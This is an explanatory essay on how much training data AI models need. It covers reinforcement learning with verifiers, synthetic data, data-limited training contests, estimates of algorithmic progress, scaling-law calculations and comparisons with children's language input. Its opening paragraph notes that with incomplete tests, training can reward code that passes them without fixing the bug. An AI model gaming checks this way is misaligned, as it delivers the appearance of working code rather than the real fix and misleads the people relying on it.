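In this way the model may find methods that no person would have demonstrated. But if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They also need checks that are hard to cheat. If the tests for a bug fix are incomplete, training will reinforce code that passes them without fixing the bug.

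DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the best-known early demonstration in January 2025. It applied this kind of training to a pretrained model without using any human-written solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model needed pretraining on human text before it could earn any reward.

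Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, is the other main response to the shortage. It can help even when it contains no new facts, because current models learn an idea from seeing it in many settings. Forethought points out that they mastered the transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, rather than from reading the original paper. When an idea has few such examples, a model can write more. However, synthetic text is often less effective than human text, and with current methods, training on it alone often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human writing. The most useful synthetic data have usually passed some check, as the successful attempts in reinforcement learning have.

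### Contests with a fixed amount of text

Reinforcement learning adds data, so it cannot show whether a better method would learn more from the same text. Contests that fix the text and vary the method test this directly. The longest-running, the BabyLM Challenge, started in 2023. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, and the organisers test the models on grammar and language understanding.

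The first contest drew more than 30 entries. The winners used a modified transformer that, on the contest's tests, outscored models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried giving the model simple text first and harder text later, as a child might meet it, but this mostly failed. The tests are narrow, though, and a model can do well on grammar without learning much about the world.

The contest still runs. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes later divisions for several languages, for text combined with other media such as images, and for small models that learn by interacting with a larger one.

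Unlike BabyLM, a 2026 contest called NanoGPT Slowrun tests what models can learn from limited data when compute is almost unlimited. Every entrant trains on the same 100 million tokens of web text for as long as they like, and the model that best predicts unseen text wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), within a few weeks the contest had produced a model that matched a standard one trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency.

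That result came from an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. Each model had 1.8 billion weights, or 18 for every token of text. A common rule for getting the most out of limited compute is about the reverse, 20 tokens for every weight. Such a large model can easily memorise its text, so entrants use strong penalties to discourage this. Combining models also helps, because each one makes somewhat different mistakes. In one record entry from March, each new model learned to match both the text and the previous model's predictions.

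The organisers were motivated by the same worry as the data side. They argue that compute grows much faster than data, so data will eventually be the limit with current methods. Their result suggests that developers can get somewhat past that limit by using more compute. How far is unclear, because large training runs use trillions of tokens rather than a billion, and the same recipe would be extremely expensive at that scale. It is also expensive to run 18 billion weights for the quality of a much smaller model.

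### Does a simulator count as data?

One objection is that these successes, apart from the text contests, all relied on a simulator or a checker, and that both are sources of data. The rules of Go determine who won each game, and the Atari software supplies both the pictures and the points. On this view, AlphaGo Zero had an unlimited supply of data.

The objection is right that the method requires a simulator, but the simulator was not what limited progress in Go. Programs had learned Go by self-play from the same rules for years before AlphaGo Zero, and two of them, NeuroGo and RLGO, reached only a weak amateur level. By 2017, the learning method and the compute available to run it had changed.

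The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a related doubt about AlphaGo Zero, saying that it did not start from a blank slate because human knowledge went into the design of the algorithm. DeepMind's list of that knowledge includes the rules, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero did not use that last fact and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The remaining knowledge is small compared with what a human player learns from books and teachers, although the design of the search draws heavily on decades of research on game-playing programs.

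Atari is the stronger evidence for methods. Every system in the comparison had the same two hours of play, and the median score rose from 14% to 129% in about five years, though the later systems were free to use more compute. The evidence from verifiers is more mixed, because mathematics problems with answers and programs with tests existed long before 2024 but were of little use until pretrained models could solve some of them.

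The objection is much stronger outside games. Ye and colleagues name robotics and healthcare as fields where large amounts of trial and error are impractical, and Wang and colleagues note that a simulator for everyday housework would be hard to build. They cite a robot controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of varied shapes. A learned simulator reduces the need for outside experience but does not remove it. EfficientZero still needed two hours with the actual game and used the on-screen score as feedback, which housework does not provide.

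Trained networks have transferred poorly between board games, so developers may not be able to train a system where simulators exist and then use it where they don't. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Forethought distinguishes the network from the algorithm that trained it, since the same algorithm mastered both games. But Go, chess and shogi all have two players, a fully visible board and an undisputed result, and self-play always supplies an opponent of equal strength. An agent that writes a business plan has no such opponent and no rule for deciding whether it has won.

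People still supply much of what replaces the simulator for language models. Companies pay experts to build environments, and in some of these the model has to recreate complex existing software, so that developers can test its version against the original. The model does not need to see how the original programmers worked, but the exercise is possible only because they wrote the program.

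## How much of the gain in training efficiency comes from algorithms?

In games, researchers can compare a new method directly with an old one. For large language models, they usually rely on a statistic called algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed score. If last year's best model took 600 units of compute to reach some score and this year's takes 100, algorithmic progress was sixfold. Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied the idea to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

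The calculation uses only the compute and the score, so better data counts as algorithmic progress too, even if it consists of thousands of practice questions that resemble the test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate technological progress, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. In the simplest version,

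C = A × T,

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Nobody observes A. Researchers divide C by T and give the result that name, whatever actually produced it.

### Current estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a more careful version. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then fitted

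C = k log F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b stands for everything else. To estimate k, they needed models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, which they define as algorithms and data together. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models qualified, and k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

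The sixfold figure is quite uncertain. The estimate is about four with k from LLaMA 2 alone and about twenty with k from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the highest b, rather than the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to nine. They left out distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs, so their sixfold figure should exclude gains from at least one kind of better data.

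Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms improve training efficiency tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The highest recent estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The paper tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Its estimate is higher partly because, when the first developer to reach a level uses a great deal of compute, the next developer's saving looks very large.

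Ho and colleagues' equation can also be used to compare, roughly, the contributions of compute and everything else. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Multiplying k by log 5 gives 0.27 capability units a year from compute, against 0.30 from everything else (b). The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured directly. On these figures, compute and everything else have contributed about equally.

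### Does Kaplan's "algorithmic progress" include data?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and outsiders have tended to overestimate their training compute. If the outside estimates were too high, statistical studies have attributed to compute some gains that belong in the remainder.

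Kaplan's term probably includes data, because he contrasts it with the compute of a training run, as the statistical studies do. Two accounts of his essay, Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), don't report a definition that treats data separately. Kaplan also says that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If Anthropic spends compute on writing better training text and the next model then needs a smaller run, the saving looks like algorithmic progress. His statement is good evidence that bigger training runs don't explain everything, but it doesn't help separate the effect of better data from that of better methods.

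Kaplan's figures also show that measured progress depends heavily on the score used. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140 between June 2024 and February 2025.

The opposite happened at OpenAI in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the logarithm of perplexity, a version of the same measure, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Progress on broad measures of capability sped up much less.

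### Changing one ingredient at a time

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that most of the remainder comes from data. His best example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the skills people test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama 2 would do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but tests don't cover these.

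Epoch AI notes that a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and that the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

Both arguments are indirect. Millidge proposed testing the question directly by training an older and a newer architecture on both older and newer data, with compute held fixed. He expected the datasets to matter far more than the architectures, though he also thought that true algorithmic progress, such as a new optimiser, had begun to contribute more by 2025.

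To report the result of such an experiment, one needs a way of dividing up the gain. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a score and better data cut it to a third, so that together they reduce it from 600 units to 100. If the methods come first, they save 300 of the 500 units, or 60%. If the data come first, they save 400 units and leave only 100 for the methods, or 20%. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, because they turn multiplication into addition:

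log 2 / log 6 ≈ 0.39.

Methods account for 39% of the sixfold gain and data for the other 61%.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran nearly the experiment Millidge had described. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, such as UltraFineWeb, draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers train a separate model to predict which pages will improve performance. Because the models had learned from different text, Patel and Han could not compare them by loss, so they used ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

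At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 66% of the gain and recipes for 34%, which is close to the split in the invented example. The sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much on old data as on new.

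Together the two factors make a 44-fold gain over six years, or less than twofold a year. The estimates for leading models are three to five times as high, so the experiment, which covers only public methods, public data and pretraining, misses most of what they measure. Its largest runs also used only about a ten-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. A small model has little capacity, so each poor page it learns from does some harm, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. The advantage of careful filtering could therefore shrink as models grow. Much of the work on models also went into making larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

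### Gains that appear only at scale

Some methods also save a larger proportion of compute as training runs grow. In a hypothetical example from Tom Davidson of Forethought (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026), a new architecture is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) kept the data the same and changed the methods. They swapped one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model represents word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from an LSTM (an older recurrent network), gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together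 reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. The improvements overlap, so multiplying individual gains can overstate the total.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the gap kept widening with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, and added up the gains since 2012.

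| Change | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other methods | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

An earlier statistical study estimated the total gain at a factor of 22,000. The experiments therefore leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues say the possible reasons include better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations and errors in their own extrapolation.

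The person who shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong cited the Gundlach paper to support it, then added a correction admitting they had misread what the paper showed about data. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments with different datasets. If data explained all of the unexplained factor of 6.5, it would account for only about 19% of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

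That does not refute Millidge either, because Gundlach and colleagues measure how well models predict text, while Millidge is talking about performance on useful tasks, which developers choose their data to improve. The two experiments also cover different periods. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the largest methodological gain of the decade came before the period they studied. For later changes to methods, the two experiments had roughly similar results, with modest savings at small scale.

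The second row of the table is hard to classify as either data or algorithms, because it is an improvement in method that consists of using more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. DeepMind's researchers showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Since compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, a run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times as much text. Developers who want the transformer's advantage at large scale therefore need more text as well as more chips.

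Scale dependence also makes the speed of algorithmic progress hard to define. A mixture-of-experts transformer passes each token through only part of the network. If a company trained the same design of this kind every year with more compute, its efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, its advantage would stay at a factor of two and would not grow. Davidson thinks the distortion is small inside AI companies, because they probably compare new methods with recent ones every few months. It matters more for long historical trends, which forecasts of AI-driven research often extrapolate.

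The 352-fold figure deserves some caution because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and calculating it required extending a curve across roughly five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues found that the first two rows still explain most of the gain if the difference in slope is 25% larger or smaller. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building large runs. With fixed compute, they might have looked for and found others.

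Old methods working better at larger scale can't explain much of the most recent progress, though. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have improved lately without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. Anthropic's modest training runs in 2026 fit that observation, but reinforcement learning is just as good an explanation for the progress, and it involves both data and algorithms.

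### Does quick catching up show that data drives progress?

Patel also has an argument that doesn't depend on training experiments. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an Epoch AI finding that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. Competitors can distill a closed model by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers, but this doesn't give them its architecture or training settings. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder than it is if those secrets drove most progress.

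There is good evidence that a model can be trained efficiently by copying another model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT and took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. By the usual measure of training efficiency, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold, and DistilBERT's only advantage was that it could learn from BERT. Anthropic says Chinese developers have kept close to American ones partly through large-scale distillation. But it also blames loopholes in US export controls, and a competitor with more chips than expected can catch up without distillation.

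Patel's claim that training tricks don't spread is weaker. Google published the transformer, and the experiment he later ran with Han relied on public recipes that recorded each year's known improvements. Some methods spread even when their inventors keep them secret. OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but DeepSeek published a working recipe four months later. Followers can also save compute with their own ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and took only 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips.

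Not every method spreads that fast. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up by the same amount only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups and reached Anthropic about a year later, though many people credit the later speed-up to AI agents helping with research. If nostalgebraist is right, a well-funded company took longer to get the full benefit of a known method than open models take to match closed ones, which is some support for Patel.

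But even if training tricks never spread, a short lag would not show that data drives progress at the frontier. A company that copies a closed model's answers uses them as data, but the model could produce them only because of how its developer trained it. If a company found a much better learning algorithm, it could build a far stronger model from the same text as everyone else. A competitor could then buy answers from that model, train on them with its own old methods and be a few months behind, even though the new algorithm had produced the entire advance.

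## How much more data do AI systems need than people?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he calls close to a million times as much.

His total for people is easy to check. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours in 18 years, and 2,000 words an hour makes 210 million. The ratio of a million is less certain, because ten trillion tokens gives a ratio of 50,000, and reaching a million would take 200 trillion. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay that takes the opposite side, says the open models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 were trained on 14.8 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, which is 74,000 and 180,000 times a person's 200 million words. Counting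 both sides in tokens would lower the ratios by roughly a quarter, since a word averages about 1.3 tokens.

These ratios compare what the learners took in, which may be far more than they needed. A leading model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no person does. Results from the BabyLM contest suggest that the gap is much smaller for grammar alone.

### What children hear

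Most estimates of children's language input are lower than Patel's. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with Patel's rate near the top. A child at the bottom of that range would hear about 22 million words by 18, and DeepSeek-V3's training text is nearly 700,000 times that. So a ratio "close to a million" is about right for children who hear the least speech, but roughly ten times too high for those who hear the most.

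*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) uses a figure of about 10 million words a year for what children hear, and adds that a three-year-old's vocabulary is still in the hundreds. At that rate, a child hears some 30 million words to learn a few hundred, which is not obviously efficient. But the 2026 study found that children gained more and more vocabulary from each additional word they heard or read. Language models did not, even those trained on speech addressed to children. The study suggests this acceleration as one possible explanation of the data gap between children and models.

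*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) tested whether children need less data because adults talk to them in short, simple sentences that become more complex over time. Models trained on such speech gained no special advantage from this progression. The paper concludes that something else in how children learn is probably responsible, perhaps that they interact with the people talking to them. *Baby Scale* (2026) makes a closer comparison by training small models on the language that individual children received. It attributes the gap between models and children to several likely causes, including the models' architecture, training and data.

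Small models can still learn from as few words as a child gets. A specially tuned model did well on purpose-built tests after training on only 5 million tokens of speech addressed to children. But nobody has produced anything like an educated adult's abilities from 200 million words.

### Driving and robots

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel argues that even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars.

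That holds for Tesla. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 70 times the teenager's waking life, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Total mileage is a poor measure of how much data the systems need, because the cars drove much of it after they had learned to drive.

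*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of the difference to the limited memory of the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. A human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If a synapse does about the same job as a weight, the largest network the car can hold is nearly 5,000 times smaller than the brain, and a smaller network needs more data to reach the same skill.

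Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that no known algorithm, even on a large computer, could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's side of the exchange accepts that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so even this optimistic guess assumes far more driving practice than Byrnes's 30 hours.

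Patel's robot example is about adapting to a new body. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended jobs with a robot arm. The operator already knows how to pick up a cup and only has to learn the controls, whereas the AI system has to learn both. The example is therefore weaker evidence about learning from scratch than about reusing old skills in a new setting, which a general agent would have to do constantly.

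### Sight, hearing and touch

A child's words come with pictures, sounds and physical contact, which a count of words leaves out. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had sent the brain 57 times as many bytes as a large collection of training text. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects his figures. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries around 10 bits a second, not the 80 LeCun assumed. The second eye adds perhaps 20% more information. That makes 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits over a 12-year-old's waking life. Forty trillion tokens of text, at about four bits each, hold 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this measure the child has received 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

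Patel puts a whole childhood of sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, thousands of times less than this. The estimates differ so much because it is unclear how much of the sensory signal is new. For example, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 720 million bits and learns almost nothing from them.

His main reply is that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same point about people born both blind and deaf, and estimates that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of sensory data. If intelligence came from the quantity of data, losing nearly all of it should make people much less intelligent, but it doesn't. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although researchers have linked seeing what words refer to with faster learning.

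This is a good reply to anyone who thinks children need petabytes of video, but it doesn't show that words are enough. Half a percent of the 12-year-old's signal would still be about 12 trillion bits, as much information as 3 trillion tokens of text, and it would include touch and the results of the child's own movements. Patel also says deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a family that signs can do so all day.

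### Would a much bigger model need much less data?

Larger models learn more from the same text, and brains are larger than models. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. Perhaps people learn efficiently because they have more connections to store what they learn.

A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, makes it possible to calculate how much this could help. They trained over 400 language models and fitted the pretraining loss as

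L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the penalty for having a small model, and B/D^β the penalty for having little data. The published constants include α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D. On a fixed budget, a model with 1% more weights must therefore train on about 1% fewer tokens. Its size penalty falls by 0.34% of itself and its data penalty rises by 0.28% of itself. At the best balance these changes cancel out, so that

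α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size penalty is then β/α, or 0.82, times the data penalty. Suppose that the data penalty is 0.100 and the size penalty 0.082, which makes 0.182 in all. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can have a data penalty of 0.182 and still reach the same loss. If D′ is the amount of data that gives this larger penalty, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5.

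Even infinitely many weights would therefore cut the data needed only about 8.5-fold. Patel puts the figure at roughly 10. It is the same for small and large training runs because A, B and E have dropped out. A model with 20 times as many weights, the ratio between Patel's figures for the brain and a leading model, would cut the data needed about 4.5-fold.

The original fit had faults, so its constants need checking. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's team had rounded β too far and that that team's fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer. They recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and fitted the formula to them again. Later papers that fit the formula to new training runs include *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) and *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025),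 which used models trained on computer programs.

| Fit | α | β | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5-fold |
| The same fit without the rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5-fold |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.4853 | 0.2983 | 5.0-fold |

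No plausible correction to the constants would raise these figures into the thousands. With β at 0.28, a thousandfold saving would need an α of about 0.05. Doubling a model's size would then reduce its size penalty by only 3%, compared with 21% in the published fit.

### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation starts from a model that balances size and data to save training compute. Developers often train a smaller model for longer instead, because it takes less compute to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that some use 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 in the balanced recipe. For such a model, the size penalty is much larger than the data penalty, and the same algebra gives a data saving of about 140-fold. Developers may therefore use some of today's training data to reduce the compute needed to run their models, though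 140 is still far below 74,000.

Applying the formula to the brain also requires extrapolating very far, since the brain has 500,000 synapses for every word heard, by Patel's figures. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Those runs had the least text for their size, fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight.

A further assumption is that model size and the amount of data affect the loss separately. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit of data depends on the model's size. Their more complicated formula predicted the loss of larger runs with an average error of 0.5%, against 2.7% for the older one. But it is no use for an infinitely large model, because in the version that *Scaling Laws for Code* fitted, such a model would reach a loss of almost zero from a single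 token.

Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of his result, and a newer formula supports him. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

Two models then have the same loss only if their sums inside the brackets are equal. The best balance between size and data follows the same rule as before, so k cancels and the saving is again (1 + β/α)^(1/β), with newly fitted exponents. On one set of runs at Meta, this loss formula cut the error in predictions for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%.

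The most serious limitation is that Hoffmann's models were trained on each token only once, so in Hoffmann's formula less data also means less training. A person can think about a sentence again, and a developer with spare compute can train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the gains from further passes shrank rapidly.

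Kim and colleagues tested how much extra compute can improve models trained on a fixed 200 million tokens, Patel's figure for a childhood. With standard methods, models beyond a certain size got worse because they memorised the text. With a penalty on large weights up to 30 times as strong as usual, loss kept falling as the models grew. Extending that trend to infinite size, they estimated that the standard recipe would need 2.29 times as much data to reach the same loss. Combining the predictions of many such models raised the estimate to 5.17 times. The best combination they trained, of five models, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data. The standard recipe already repeated the text, so the data saving over a single pass would be larger.

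The organisers of the NanoGPT Slowrun contest have since gone further in *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026). They save a copy of a model at the end of each short training cycle, train each copy partly to match the one before, as the contest's March record entry did, and weight the copies' predictions by how much they help on unseen text. After 960 passes over 100 million tokens, the group of copies predicted text as well as an ordinary model trained on 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of simple questions, the average saving in data was 16-fold. If DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 achieved a 16-fold saving, they would still use roughly 5,000 to 11,000 times as much data as a person.

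The data savings might not carry over to large runs. Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more text, based on experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues, who tried only repeating and paraphrasing text, found that extra compute helps less as the model and the dataset grow. Byrnes doubts that such repetition belongs in a comparison with people, because someone who is replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new. A person also couldn't go over a childhood's words 960 times, since at 2,000 words an hour that would take 960 childhoods.

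### Learning from a few examples

Comparing a person with an untrained network is also unfair because adults have years of experience (whether evolution supplied a kind of pretraining as well is a separate question). *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but they took over 20 minutes when they could no longer recognize a ladder or a monster by its looks. Hiding such cues barely slowed a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller related game, because it had no prior knowledge of what ladders were for.

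A trained language model can also use its training to learn new tasks quickly. In in-context learning, the model receives a few examples of a new task in its input and then does the task, without any change to its weights. The attention mechanism lets it draw on the examples as it processes each later word. A leading model will often use an invented notation correctly after one example, and it can work with an unfamiliar software library after reading the manual once. The essay compares this to a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped horse, and who needs only that one example because the child already knows about animals.

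This is the best evidence that much of the gap lies in the first stage of learning. Patel replies that the gap persists after that stage. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but developers still pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes for models already trained on internet text. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

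Both observations can be true because in-context learning works best when the new task resembles things the model has seen, as a new software library resembles thousands of old ones. What the model learns this way is also lost once the examples are no longer in its input. Developers who want a lasting or unfamiliar skill therefore have to train the weights, using the expert examples. Some of this training is wasteful. Kim and colleagues gave a small pretrained model further training on mathematical text. Eight copies working together, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, scored slightly higher than one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

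### Common tasks and rare ones

Patel thinks the gap in data needs matters little for work that many people do. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do that reading in one training run and use what it learned in billions of sessions.

Suppose that training a skill costs F, each use of the model costs c, and a person charges w for the same job. The model is cheaper once the number of uses, n, satisfies

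n > F / (w − c).

If training a model costs $50 million, and the model does for $1 a job that a person charges $20 for, it pays for itself after about 2.6 million jobs. Companies process far more invoices than that. But if a procedure is unique to one firm and its staff follow it 100,000 times a year, recovering the training cost would take 26 years. It would take about three months with a learner that needed a hundredth of the data, and so perhaps a hundredth of the money.

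*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reaches a similar view from the other side of the dispute. It argues that even if models stayed 100 times less sample-efficient than people forever, they could still automate jobs rapidly. People would keep the work that is too rare to justify training a model, or that changes faster than developers can retrain one. The amount of such work depends on the job. Patel thinks software engineers often face problems far from anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

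## How much does natural selection learn in each generation?

People may learn quickly partly because evolution prepared them to, and a count of the words they hear doesn't include that preparation. How much evolution could have contributed depends on how fast natural selection can add information to a species' genes.

Natural selection changes a population somewhat as training changes a model, though it has no aims. Individuals whose DNA helps them survive and breed leave more copies of it, so DNA that suits the environment becomes common. According to *Game changing mutation* (2025), Chastain and colleagues showed that sexual reproduction under weak selection corresponds to a learning algorithm called multiplicative weights, which keeps a weight for each option and multiplies it by a factor that depends on how well the option did.

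Fitness is very poor feedback, though, because it is only a count of surviving offspring. When a lion catches an antelope, the outcome doesn't show whether weak legs, poor hearing or bad luck was to blame. The antelope's copies of thousands of useful genes are lost along with any that contributed to its death.

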